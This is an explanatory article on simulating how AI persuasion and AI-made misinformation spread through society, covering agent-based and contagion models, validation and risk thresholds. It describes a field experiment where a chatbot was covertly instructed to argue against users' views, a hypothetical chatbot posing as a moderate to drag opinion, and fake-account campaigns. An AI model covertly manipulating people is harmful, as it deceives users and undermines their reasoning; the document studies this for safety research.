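# Simulating how AI influence spreads through society: agent-based models and populations of language-model agents

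## What these simulations are and what they are asked to estimate

In a social simulation, a researcher creates an artificial population on a computer, lets its members act on one another, and observes what happens to the whole population. Social scientists have used the method since the early 1970s to study subjects such as residential segregation, political polarization and financial instability. Some now use it to study how far public opinion would move if chatbots argued with millions of people at once, how far an AI-written false story would travel, and what a platform or regulator could do about either. Their usual tool is the agent-based model, in which many agents, each standing for a person or an account, affect one another and produce an overall pattern that nobody programmed directly.

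Researchers simulate the spread of AI influence because experiments measure only its effect on individuals. Google DeepMind (2026) describes one such experiment, in which researchers record participants' attitudes, randomly assign participants to explicit steering by a chatbot, non-explicit steering or no AI, and then measure attitudes and behaviour again. The difference between the groups is the chatbot's effect on the people in the study. Its effect on a country also depends on whether people who change their minds tell others, whether feeds promote or bury the message, whether journalists repeat or debunk it, and whether the other side has chatbots too. Researchers can't measure that effect experimentally, because they can't expose one country to a manipulative chatbot and keep an identical country as a control.

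Influence has no obvious indispensable step that an evaluator could test to rule out harm. Some other dangers do have such a step, and if a model cannot help an attacker past it, the rest of the plan hardly matters. With influence, a weak message can matter if enough people pass it on, and a very persuasive one can have almost no effect because hardly anyone reads it. An estimate of the harm therefore has to cover every stage from the message to its effect on society.

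A simulation also has to define what counts as harm, because only counting how many agents change their minds doesn't distinguish manipulation from legitimate persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separates rational persuasion, which appeals to reasoning and evidence, from harmful manipulation, which bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason.

### Schelling's segregation model

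In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), Schelling worked out the best-known agent-based model by hand, using two kinds of counter. The model shows the logic of the method better than most later ones do.

Schelling's example starts with a row of 70 counters, 35 stars and 35 zeros, in random order. Each counter stands for a household that wants at least half of its eight nearest neighbours, four on either side, to be of its own kind. (Households near the ends have fewer neighbours and a slightly different rule.) At first, 26 households are discontented. Going from left to right, each of them moves to the nearest point where half its neighbours would be like itself, squeezing in between two others. Every move changes both the neighbourhood the household leaves and the one it enters, so some discontented households become content without moving, and some contented ones become discontented.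 After the first round, eight households are newly discontented. Once they have taken their turn, every household is content.

By now the row consists of six solid blocks averaging about 12 households, and 81.5% of all neighbours are of the same kind. Thirty households have no neighbour of the other kind, though none of them asked for this. Strictly alternating stars and zeros would have met every household's demand.

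Schelling got the same sort of result on a 13-by-16 board with some squares left empty. The share of like neighbours rose from about half to about four-fifths. Moving the households in a different order changed where the blocks formed but not their general character. But segregation was slight when households wanted about a third of their neighbours to be like themselves, and striking when they wanted half.

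He wrote that the model's quantities were unlikely to have any analogue in the real world, although comparisons between runs might carry over to some extent. He had also left out organized exclusion and sorting by income, and he conceded that individual choice might be only the third most important cause of segregation. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) are more critical in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, pointing out that the model seems to present segregation as a natural result of mutual dislike, while leaving out structural racism, white flight and red-lining.

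In one variation of his model, Schelling had households want three neighbours of their own kind and be indifferent to the other kind. The board ended up about as segregated as before, so the segregation alone does not show which preference produced it. Larooij and Törnberg argue more generally that an agent-based model can supply a sufficient explanation of a pattern but not a necessary one. A simulation in which bots polarize the public therefore does not show that bots polarized the real public.

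### The stall and the return with language models

The method spread as computers became widely available. According to Larooij and Törnberg, it grew substantially in the 1990s and early 2000s, acquiring its own journal and a European association, but stalled around 2010. Modellers had often based their agents' rules on what seemed sensible, which became harder to defend once digital records of actual behaviour were plentiful. Journals began to require comparisons with real data, which were difficult to make for many models. Attempts to replicate published models mostly failed, and some findings turned out to be the result of software bugs. Attention shifted to researchers who analysed large datasets directly.

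Physicists who study how opinions change kept working through the stall. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) describes how their subfield became much more active after 2009, partly because of the same surge in data. But in mainstream social science, only a minority of researchers still favored agent-based models.

Language models revived this kind of simulation, and dozens followed two early projects by Joon Sung Park and colleagues. In 2022 Park's team populated a synthetic version of the forum site Reddit with generated conversations and tested whether people could tell them from real ones. In 2023 a team under Park placed language-model agents in a small virtual town resembling *The Sims*, where the agents remembered, planned and talked to one another.

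In Schelling's row, each household follows one rule: it counts its like neighbours and moves if there are too few. If a language model replaced that rule, the program would write a persona for the household (its age, income and politics, say), describe the street, and prompt the model to decide whether to stay or go. The program would then turn the reply into an action in the simulation. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2025) call this using the language model as the agent's cognitive architecture in *Integrating LLM in Agent-Based Social Simulation*.

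Language-model agents have an advantage over rule-based agents for studying AI persuasion because they can read a message and respond to its argument. A rule-based agent cannot read, so the researcher has to decide beforehand how likely a message is to convince it, for instance 3%. Most older opinion models could not include the content of an argument because they represented an opinion as a number or a yes or no.

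Language-model agents are harder to control than agents that follow fixed rules. Schelling could raise the share of similar neighbors each household demanded from a third to a half and know exactly what he had changed. A language model has no such setting, and Larooij and Törnberg note that it is virtually impossible to determine why a given prompt produces a given reply, or to count on the same reply next time. The model may also reproduce a finding from its training text, a problem called data leakage. If language-model households sorted themselves into blocks, the result might reflect how households behave, or only the fifty years of writing about Schelling in the training text.

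Taillandier and colleagues add two distortions. Language models drift towards an "average persona", so a simulated public holds a narrower range of opinions than a real one. Developers also train commercial models to be helpful and harmless, which can make the agents less likely to act out hostility or radicalization. A simulation built on them could then miss catastrophic but plausible outcomes. The researchers argue this in a position paper and have not measured the effect in simulated societies, but if they are right, such simulations would understate the risk. They consider language-model agents useful in interactive simulations and serious games, but doubtful for explanation or prediction.

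### Possible mechanisms, policy comparisons and predictions

Whether such faults invalidate a simulation depends on its purpose. Suppose a researcher wonders whether a few hundred AI-run accounts could lead a community to believe a rumour when its members believe things only after hearing them from several people. Schelling answered this kind of question, about whether a mechanism could produce a pattern. If the community comes to believe the rumour in the simulation, that outcome is possible under the simulation's assumptions. The researcher mostly needs to show that the model's rules are plausible and that the result holds across repeated runs and reasonable changes to the settings. The researcher doesn't need a record of an actual rumour, but the result can't be used to estimate how often such a thing happens.

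A platform deciding between a warning label and a cap on forwarding needs to compare the two policies. The simulated totals can be wrong as long as the better policy comes out ahead. Sargent (2012), in *Verification and validation of simulation models*, distinguishes checking the direction of a model's output from checking its precise magnitude, and for this purpose direction may be enough. An error that inflates the rumour's reach equally under both policies does not affect the comparison. But errors can differ between policies. If simulated users obey labels and real users ignore them, the label will come out ahead in the simulation and fail on the platform. A good match with everyday traffic does not rule out this error, so the model has to be checked against cases where someone intervened and recorded how people reacted.

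Predicting a quantity is the most demanding task. To answer "How many votes would this chatbot change?", a simulation must get the magnitude right and give a realistic margin of error. The convincing test is to forecast outcomes that the modeller did not know when the model was finished, and to succeed several times, since one success could be luck. Holding back part of an old dataset is a weaker test than it looks, because the modeller often knows the held-back data too and can keep adjusting the model until it fits.

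Sargent's rule is that a model's validity has to be determined separately for each question it is meant to answer, so validating a model for one of these purposes does not validate it for another. It is very tempting to skip this, because a simulation built to show that a mechanism is possible also produces percentages, just like one built to predict them.

### How modellers check the numbers

Calibrating a simulation means setting its parameters so that the output fits known data. In a simulation of a chatbot campaign before a referendum, for example, the modeller might adjust how often agents share the chatbot's claims until the simulated sharing rate matches a platform's logs for the spring. Validating the simulation means checking its output against data not used to build the model, such as the platform's logs for the summer. If a calibrated model hasn't been validated, we know only that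 its parameters could be made to fit the known data.

The comparison also needs a baseline, a simple method that the simulation must beat. One baseline is to assume that every voter keeps last month's opinion. If that predicts the next poll as well as the simulated chatbot campaign does, the simulation has not improved the prediction.

Sargent defines operational validity as accuracy sufficient for the model's intended purpose, over the intended range of cases. A referendum model that is typically off by four points might be accurate enough to choose between two very different ways of countering a chatbot campaign, but useless for judging whether the campaign would swing a close vote. Sargent wants modellers to state the accuracy they need before they start building or very soon after, so that they can't decide later that whatever accuracy they achieved is enough. Larooij and Törnberg use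 a similar minimum standard for language-model simulations. The check has to test the mechanism or outcome that the model is about and use human data or pre-registered experiments, and the result has to hold over multiple runs.

The range of cases is a problem for simulations of AI persuasion because there are no records of the situation that worries people most, a population exposed to systems more persuasive than any so far. Sargent writes that when modellers cannot observe the system, they usually cannot reach an extremely high degree of confidence in the model. They can explore how the model behaves and compare it with other models, but neither shows them what people actually do.

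### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Demand for numerical estimates comes largely from safety policy. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on acceptable estimated risk, stated as the likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries have such thresholds. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. A hypothetical equivalent for persuasion would bar developers from releasing a model that raises the probability of a covert campaign reversing a national vote by more than one in a thousand.

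A capability threshold is a stated level of measured ability that triggers safeguards. For instance, a developer might have to restrict a chatbot once a controlled trial shows that it shifts attitudes by ten points more than a human-written leaflet does. Capability is easier to measure than risk, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identifies capability thresholds as the most common approach in developers' safety frameworks.

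Google DeepMind (2025) introduced one such threshold for influence in September 2025, a "Critical Capability Level" for harmful manipulation, and version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, still lists the category. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the level concerns models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts", a definition that does not quantify "substantially".

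Koessler and colleagues suggest a way to set capability thresholds. A developer or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable, then builds a risk model, a map of the pathways from risk factors to harm, and uses it to find the capability at which the risk would become too high. For persuasion, the risk model would have to convert an effect on one person in a conversation into the probability of a given harm to a society. A simulated society might be used to make this conversion, which requires a quantitative prediction. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues judged AI risk estimates to be still highly unreliable. They recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, but not as the sole basis for them, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

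## Mathematical models of how messages and opinions spread

To estimate a chatbot's effect on a society from its effect on one person, a modeller needs a rule for how people then affect one another. Models of sharing track whether each person has passed on a message, to find how far it spreads. In models of opinion, everyone holds a position on a scale and keeps adjusting it in response to other people. The basic rules are short enough to work through by hand, which makes it easier to see how much of a simulation's result comes from the modeller's choice of rule.

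### Rules for passing on a message

Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2003) set out the two standard sharing models in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* while working out whom an advertiser should target first. Both models run in steps on a network of contacts. A person becomes "active" by adopting or sharing something, and stays active.

In the independent cascade model, a person $v$ who has just become active gets one chance to activate each contact $w$ who is still inactive. The attempt succeeds with probability $p_{v,w}$, which the modeller sets for each pair and which does not depend on what happened earlier in the run. If it succeeds, $w$ becomes active at the next step and gets the same chance with their own contacts. The cascade ends when nobody new becomes active in a step.

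In the linear threshold model, person $v$ gives each contact $w$ a weight $b_{v,w}$, and the weights of all $v$'s contacts add up to at most 1. Before the run starts, the program draws a threshold $\theta_v$ for each person at random between 0 and 1. Person $v$ becomes active once the weights of their active contacts reach that threshold:

$$\sum_{w\ \text{active}} b_{v,w} \ \ge\ \theta_v$$

Suppose $v$ has four contacts with a weight of 0.25 each and draws a threshold of 0.6. If two contacts are active, their total weight is 0.5 and $v$ stays inactive. A third active contact raises the total to 0.75, so $v$ becomes active.

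The independent cascade is a simple contagion because each exposure has its own chance of working. The linear threshold model is not quite a complex contagion, because one contact is enough for the quarter of people in $v$'s position who draw a threshold of 0.25 or less. To make a contagion always need several sources, the modeller has to fix the threshold, for example at two contacts or at half of them.

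Kempe and colleagues proved that in both of their models, starting accounts, such as a campaign's fake accounts, have diminishing returns. On average, adding an account to a set extends the campaign's reach by no more than adding it to a smaller set contained in the first. A campaign can therefore choose accounts one at a time, taking the best addition at each step, and get at least about 63% of the best possible reach. There is no such guarantee with fixed thresholds, because one account may persuade nobody until a second is added, when the two together set off the whole cascade.

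### Cascade size and the reproduction number

A simpler calculation ignores who knows whom and uses only the reproduction number, R. If a post leads to R further shares on average, and each of those leads to R more, the expected size of the cascade, counting the original post, is

$$1 + R + R^2 + R^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R} \qquad \text{for } R < 1.$$

Mathematicians call this a branching process. It assumes that people never share the message with someone who has already seen it. The table below gives the expected size for three values of R, before and after a language model rewords the message so that each share leads to 5% more shares.

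| R | Expected size | Expected size with R 5% higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 18 |
| 0.99 | 100 | no finite limit |

The same improvement in wording adds almost nothing to the reach of a message with a low R, but nearly doubles the reach of one with an R of 0.9. In the last row, it pushes R above 1, where the sum grows without limit. A real cascade would then either die out early by chance or continue until it ran short of new people.

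Errors in measuring R grow in the same way. Suppose each sharer has 100 followers and each follower shares with a probability of 0.9%, so that R is 0.9. A researcher who estimated that probability from 36,000 exposures would have a 95% margin of error of about ±0.1 for R. The expected cascade could then be from five shares to an unlimited number. This range allows only for sampling error, and the people in the study may also share more or less readily than people on the platform.

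Most cascades are smaller than the average. If each sharer prompts an average of 0.9 further shares (R = 0.9) and the number follows a Poisson distribution, about 41% of posts get no shares at all, and a few large cascades bring the average size up to ten.

### Exposures and sources

The branching calculation treats every exposure alike. If one exposure persuades someone with probability $P$, then $E$ exposures persuade them with probability $1-(1-P)^E$. With $P$ at 2%, fifty posts from a single account have a 64% chance of persuading someone. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, argued that for costly, risky or controversial behaviour, the number of different people the exposures come from matters. In such a complex contagion, the fifty posts count as one source. One reason they give is that a surprising story seems more credible when several people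 tell it.

Their central example is a ring. For instance, 16 people numbered in order around a circle could each have ties to the two nearest people on either side. Persons 1 and 2 start a behaviour, and others adopt it only once at least two of their contacts have. Persons 3 and 16 each have ties to both starters, so they adopt at the first step. Person 4 has a tie to person 2 but not to person 1, so has to wait for person 3. The behaviour spreads by one person in each direction at every step and fills the ring in seven steps.

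If we add a tie between person 1 and person 9, on the far side of the ring, person 9 has only one active contact and does not adopt until the behaviour has spread most of the way round. The ring still takes seven steps to fill. If one exposure were enough, person 9 would adopt immediately and the behaviour would spread from there too. On a ring of 1,000 people, that one tie would cut the time for a simple contagion from 250 steps to about 125.

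The shortcut needs three ties to carry a behaviour that needs two sources. Two of them give one distant person two active contacts. Once that person adopts the behaviour, the third tie gives a neighbour a second active contact. Three ties also carry the behaviour from each neighbourhood to the next around this ring, so cutting one stops it there. If a researcher cuts a local tie to create the long one, as Centola and Macy did, the behaviour has to reach the people beyond the cut from the other side of the ring. Cuts on both sides of the starting pair can keep it from reaching anyone beyond them. Centola and Macy concluded that long ties, which speed up the spread of diseases and news, can hinder complex contagions.

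That conclusion depends on nobody ever adopting after a single exposure. Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018), in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, gave each person with one active contact a small probability of adopting at every step. The behaviour then spreads slowly along the ring until the stretch of adopters is long enough that two of them have long ties to the same distant person, and it starts spreading from there too. If the probability is high enough, replacing short ties with long ones speeds up even a complex contagion. The probability needed falls as the network grows, to roughly a tenth for a network a hundred times larger.

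Eckles and colleagues note that their result requires people to mostly stick with what they have adopted. Centola and Macy had also tried random adoption, but their simulated people reconsidered at every step, and early adopters tended to drop out. People rarely reconsider a repost every few minutes, so Eckles and colleagues' version seems more realistic for online sharing.

### AI-made misinformation under each kind of contagion

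Under simple contagion, an AI-run campaign gains from posting more, because each extra post is another chance to persuade someone. Better wording raises that chance for each post. Spreading posts widely also helps, since two posts that reach the same people partly duplicate each other.

Under complex contagion, a thousand posts from one account have no more effect than one post. An influence campaign would do better to run a few dozen accounts that look like unrelated people and get the same targets to follow several of them. Language models make both mass posting and running many accounts cheaper. But copying a post already cost almost nothing, whereas maintaining dozens of distinct personas used to require staff, so AI would probably make more difference if rumours spread by complex contagion than by simple contagion.

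The number of fake sources a campaign needs also depends on whether a person's threshold is a number of contacts or a fraction of them, a distinction Centola and Macy make. If someone with 200 contacts needs to hear a rumour from two, two fake accounts are enough. If that person needs to hear it from a tenth of their contacts, the campaign has to get more than 20 fake accounts into their feed, because contacts who stay silent count against the rumour.

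Törnberg (2018), in *Echo chambers and viral misinformation*, modelled misinformation as a complex contagion with fractional thresholds. His model has no AI, but it covers the situation a network of fake accounts would try to create, in which a tight group repeats a story to itself and to outsiders. Each run had 100 people, who had eight contacts each on average, and 20 of these people formed the echo chamber. Törnberg replaced some of the ties between the 20 and outsiders with ties inside the group. He then activated one random member of the group and all of that person's contacts, and recorded whether the story reached more than half the network.

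At a threshold of 0.27, where someone with eight contacts needs three of them to share, the story succeeded in about 65% of runs without an echo chamber. With one, the success rate peaked at more than 85%, when Törnberg moved about 60% of the outside ties. The echo chamber supplied enough sharers to meet other people's thresholds. When he moved more than about 70% of the ties, success fell quickly, probably because too few ties were left to carry the story out of the group. Up to a point, the echo chamber helped more when its members were easier to convince than everyone else. He found much the same pattern in networks generated from politicians' retweets.

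The 20-point difference appeared at an intermediate threshold. The echo chamber made little difference when thresholds were so high that nothing spread or so low that everything did. The runs also began with about nine of the 100 people already active, which is a large share for the start of a rumour. The model doesn't distinguish falsehood from truth, so an accurate story that needed three sharers would benefit just as much. Törnberg argues that rumours need several sources, because one friend who says vaccines cause autism is easy to dismiss and many friends are not, but he doesn't measure this. His model makes it plausible that a ring of AI accounts with enough real followers could help such a rumour spread, but it doesn't show whether real rumours need several sources.

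Choi, Chun and colleagues (2020), in *Rumor Propagation is Amplified by Echo Chambers in Social Media*, studied 125 real rumours and the 289,202 tweets and retweets that carried them. Rumours that echo-chamber members helped spread tended to travel further and faster. This agrees with Törnberg's model but supports it only weakly. Choi and colleagues defined an echo chamber as a group of users who had spread the same rumours, and a rumour that travels far for any other reason is also more likely to be shared by some of those users.

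### What kind of contagion real sharing follows

The best direct evidence for complex contagion comes from Centola's (2010) *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*. Centola recruited 1,528 people from health websites and gave each of them six or eight anonymous "health buddies". In half of the networks, a person's buddies tended to be one another's buddies too, and in the other half, Centola rewired the ties at random. He then had one person in each network invite their buddies to join a health forum that nobody outside the study could see. Each person who joined triggered invitations to their own buddies.

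Over six paired trials, the forum reached an average of 54% of people in the clustered networks and 38% in the random ones, and it spread about four times as fast in the clustered networks. People were significantly more likely to join after a second invitation than after one. A third invitation raised the likelihood by a smaller amount, and further invitations made no significant difference.

These results fit social reinforcement but not a strict rule that adoption requires two sources. Each network started with a single sender, so the first people to join must have done so after one invitation. According to Eckles and colleagues, this kind of early adoption makes long ties useful again in large networks, but Centola's networks had at most 144 people. Registering for a forum also takes more effort than reposting a headline, and Centola and Macy counted a highly contagious rumour, which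 people repeat on first hearing, as a simple contagion.

Data on news sharing are much more plentiful, but harder to interpret. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) analysed about 126,000 Twitter cascades in *The spread of true and false news online* and found that false stories spread farther, faster, deeper and more broadly than true ones. Deeper means that the longest chain of reposts was longer, and broader means that more people reposted at the same distance from the original. These differences might suggest that false stories spread by a different mechanism, through long person-to-person chains, while true news goes out in a single broadcast.

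Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, showed that the data don't support this. Large cascades tend to be deep and broad simply because they are large. When Juul and Ugander compared true and false cascades of equal size, the differences in shape almost disappeared. Differences remained between videos, pictures, news and petitions, so the method can detect them. False news therefore seems to spread in much the same way as true news but with a somewhat higher R, and when R is near 1, a small increase can produce much larger cascades. The similarity between the mechanisms doesn't show whether people need one source or several.

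Hébert-Dufresne, Scarpino and Young (2019), in *Interacting contagions are indistinguishable from social reinforcement*, explain why checking whether people become more likely to share, per exposure, as more of their contacts do cannot distinguish social reinforcement from simple contagions that interact. Suppose that a rumour about rigged voting machines spreads more easily among people who have heard another rumour, about corrupt election officials, and that both are simple contagions. Where many people share the voting-machine rumour, the other is probably circulating too, so each exposure seems to have more effect as the number of sharers grows.

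The researchers proved that, in a population where everyone mixes with everyone, two interacting simple contagions can produce exactly the same curve over time as one complex contagion. They also simulated networks of 10,000 people whose ties were all known. There, the number of active contacts a person had when they adopted was enough to identify a lone simple contagion, but not to distinguish a complex contagion from two interacting simple ones.

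*Simpson's paradox explains the ubiquity of nonlinear, threshold, and complex contagions* (Hébert-Dufresne, Allard and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same illusion can arise without a second rumour. Suppose some groups are sceptical, with a 1% chance of sharing per exposure, and others are credulous, with a 20% chance. A group with only one sharer could easily be of either kind, but a group with ten is probably credulous. If a researcher pools all the groups, the chance per exposure seems to rise steeply with the number of sharers, even though each person's chance stays the same however many sources they have. In one of the paper's examples, pooling groups that each follow a simple contagion produces what looks like a sharp threshold.

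This matters for AI misinformation because someone could fit a threshold model closely to platform data and conclude that fake sources are the main danger. If the threshold came from differences between groups, adding fake sources would work no better than adding the same number of exposures from one account. Centola's experiment is less open to this objection because he assigned people to their places at random, which kept eager people from clustering together. A similar experiment on false news that varied the number of apparent sources while holding the number of exposures constant would be more useful here than another large set of cascades.

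### Models of opinion change

Sharing a message isn't the same as believing it, and models of opinion try to capture what happens to belief. In the notation of Starnini and colleagues, $x_i(t)$ is the opinion of person $i$ at time $t$, here a number from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). In the DeGroot model, everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions around them:

$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j(t)$$

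The weight $w_{ij}$ is how much person $i$ listens to person $j$. People can also give weight to their own current opinion, and each person's weights add up to 1.

The Friedkin-Johnsen model adds an attachment to the opinion a person started with:

$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda_i \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j(t) + (1-\lambda_i)\, x_i(0)$$

Here $\lambda_i$, between 0 and 1, measures how open person $i$ is to influence, and $x_i(0)$ is their starting opinion. With $\lambda_i = 1$ this is the DeGroot model, and with $\lambda_i = 0$ the person's opinion never changes.

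In bounded-confidence models, people ignore anyone whose opinion is too far from their own. In the version by Hegselmann and Krause,

$$x_i(t+1) = \frac{1}{|N_i(t)|} \sum_{j \in N_i(t)} x_j(t)$$

where $N_i(t)$ is the set of people, including $i$, whose opinions at time $t$ differ from $x_i(t)$ by no more than a confidence radius $\varepsilon$, and $|N_i(t)|$ is how many of them there are.

The choice between these rules can decide the result by itself. Take a population in which everyone starts at 0, and add a chatbot that stays at 1 whatever anyone tells it. Suppose people give the chatbot 1% of their weight and one another the rest. In the DeGroot model the gap between people and chatbot shrinks by 1% at each step. They are halfway there after 69 steps and end up agreeing with it completely. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model with $\lambda_i = 0.5$, they settle at about 0.01. In the bounded-confidence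 model with a radius of 0.2, the chatbot has no effect, because nobody listens to a position so far from their own. (A chatbot that posed as a moderate at 0.15 could draw everyone to 0.15, and then move on in small steps.)

A persuasion experiment that measures opinions only once, right after the conversation, can't distinguish between the first two models. If the modeller doubles the chatbot's weight in the Friedkin-Johnsen model, both models predict a shift of 0.01 after one step, but the Friedkin-Johnsen opinion eventually settles at about 0.02 while the other reaches 1. The models differ in whether people drift back towards their old opinions, so a simulation of long-run influence needs data on decay at least as much as an accurate estimate of the initial effect.

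Language-model agents don't seem to follow an averaging rule. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) told agents with a yes-or-no opinion what share of their peers disagreed, then asked for a final answer. The agents kept their opinion when few peers disagreed and switched sharply around a threshold. Gemini 1.5 Flash switched only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o mini switched when only a minority did. Both models are old now, but the comparison shows that researchers who choose a language model for a simulation also choose a threshold, perhaps without knowing it.

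### Sharing in networks of 1,000 language-model agents

Researchers can measure the sharing rule directly in a population of language-model agents, unlike in a human population. Baumann and Starnini (November 2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, did this with a small open-weight model, Mistral 7B. They used three kinds of network, each with 1,000 agents: random ones with an average of two contacts, random ones with an average of five, and ones with a few highly connected hubs. Some agents, between 2% and 26% in most runs, started out sharing one of four short political posts about migration, defunding the police or gun rights. Whenever more of an agent's contacts had shared the post, the program told the agent how many of its contacts supported the post and asked whether to reshare it, yes or no.

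The number of sharers needed to make an agent likely to share a post rose with its number of contacts, but less than proportionally, so neither a fixed number nor a fixed fraction describes the agents' behavior. An agent with 2 sharers among 10 contacts shared at most 1% of the time, but one with 20 among 100 shared 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post. Sharing became more likely than not at around six or seven sharers for an agent with 20 contacts, and at 12 to 18 for an agent with 152.

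A post's content mattered most for agents with few contacts. When one of three contacts had shared a post, an agent passed on "Everybody should have the right to own a gun" 82% of the time, and the other posts at most 23% of the time. So in sparse parts of the network, the gun post spread almost like a simple contagion, while the others needed reinforcement. A simulation that assigns one kind of contagion to all misinformation would not reproduce this difference.

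Baumann and Starnini then tried to predict the cascades without the language model. They asked it 200 times for each combination of post, number of contacts $k$ and number of sharers $m$, and recorded the share of yes answers, $f(m,k)$. An agent gets a new chance each time another contact shares, so the probability that it has shared by the time $m$ contacts have is

$$1 - \prod_{m'=1}^{m} \bigl(1 - f(m',k)\bigr)$$

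where $m'$ runs through the counts it has seen on the way. If $f$ were 10% at each of the first five counts, the agent would have a 41% chance of having shared by the fifth.

Simple agents that drew their decisions at random from these measured probabilities closely reproduced the cascades of the full simulation, including the starting share at which a post suddenly began to spread widely. Two of the posts spread slightly earlier than predicted. A set of equations using the same probabilities did about as well without any simulation. Measuring the probabilities took about two million queries per post.

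Baumann and Starnini also tried a simpler rule, which averaged the responses over agents with different numbers of contacts so that only the fraction of sharers counted. In the networks with hubs, its predictions of the share of agents reached were off by an average of 17 to 38 percentage points, depending on the post. For the gun post in the sparsest network, it missed a large cascade. As in the branching process, the errors were worst near the tipping point because the equations multiply a small error by $1/(1-G')$, where $G'$ plays the same role as R.

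The detailed rule's success is not very surprising, because these agents had no memory or individual personas and responded only to the post and two numbers, so a complete table of their responses describes them fully. Agents that remember earlier conversations or read their contacts' arguments would need a far larger table. The study also used only one language model and one prompt, which told the agents to maximize engagement, and it didn't test the predictions on people. Baumann and Starnini describe the human evidence as mixed. In one study they cite, of how people adopted Skype, the fraction of contacts who had to be using it before a person joined didn't appear to depend on how many contacts that person had. If people share posts that way too, a simulation that used these agents to represent people would make well-connected users share posts too readily.

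## Persuasion experiments as a source of model parameters

A researcher can query a language model two million times to find out when it shares a post, but people won't answer that many questions. The parameters for a simulated human public therefore have to come from persuasion experiments on a few thousand people at a time. A model of AI influence needs five numbers from these experiments: the chance that the message reaches a person, the effect of one exposure, the rate at which that effect fades, the extra effect of a second or tenth exposure, and the chance that a persuaded person passes the view on.

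Researchers have measured some of these numbers much better than others. Many experiments give the effect of one exposure, but there is little evidence on exposure in ordinary chatbot use. Studies of how the effect fades often include only one follow-up survey. The effect of repeated exposure is even harder to estimate, because researchers have often looked only at the immediate effect of a single conversation, as *Talk2AI* (2026) notes in presenting a dataset of repeated persuasive conversations. The last number is mostly a guess, because none of the experiments below recorded whether participants went on to persuade anyone else.

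### Exposure in an eight-week field experiment

The best evidence on exposure comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). They built their own chatbot platform, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After giving people a month to get used to the platform, they randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

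For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a chatbot that had a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. The chatbot was told to do this only when a conversation offered a natural opening, at most once per conversation and in a sentence or two. The other 1,738 people used the same chatbot without the instruction. At the end, 632 of the 1,738 had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, while everyone else chatted with a chatbot about autumn.

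The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and because it fits easily into talk about jobs and money. But after five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen the chatbot mention it. They then added an economic news story and some suggested economic topics to everyone's home page, and the share rose to 60% by the end. The chatbot had raised basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations. It sometimes hedged, so only 44% of the group had a conversation in which it clearly argued its assigned side.

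Covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 SD (95% interval 0 to 0.069), and the single overt conversation moved them by 0.36 SD (0.305 to 0.412). If the participants had been voting on a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects would have shifted the vote by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

A modeller who knew only the exposure rate and the effect of the overt conversation would multiply them:

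$$0.60 \times 0.36 = 0.216\ \text{SD}$$

That is about six times the observed effect. Dividing 0.034 by 0.60 gives about 0.057 SD per exposed person. Velez and colleagues put it at 0.068 SD because they counted only people who had heard the assigned side argued. By either estimate, exposed people moved less than a fifth as far as people who had the overt conversation.

Low exposure reduced the effect by a factor of 1.7, and the weaker response of exposed people reduced it by a further factor of 6.4, which together account for the tenfold gap between covert and overt persuasion. A simulation that took the exposure rate from the field and the effect size from a survey experiment would correct for low exposure but not for the weaker response, so it would still overstate the effect.

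The response was weaker partly because the covert messages were shorter. A covert conversation contained a median of 54 words about basic income, while the chatbot wrote 212 words in the overt one. Timing also matters, since people answered the survey right after the overt conversation but perhaps weeks after a covert remark. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening to mention basic income within a day of the final survey, the effect per exposed person was 0.14 SD. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that replacing a debate with a passing remark cut the effect from 0.36 to 0.14 SD, and that the passage of time roughly halved the remaining effect. This division is rough because the people who talked about money just before the survey may have differed from the rest, and the margins of error are wide.

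*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that the amount of text matters. In the study, AI models and several kinds of human persuader argued with British participants about ten policy issues. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, and shifted opinions by about 14 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human debaters, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its effect fell by 4.2 points. It was then no more persuasive than championship debaters who had practised against it. One exposure to the same language model can therefore have different effects, so a modeller has to decide whether "exposure" means a fourteen-minute debate, the median in this study, or two sentences in an answer about household budgeting.

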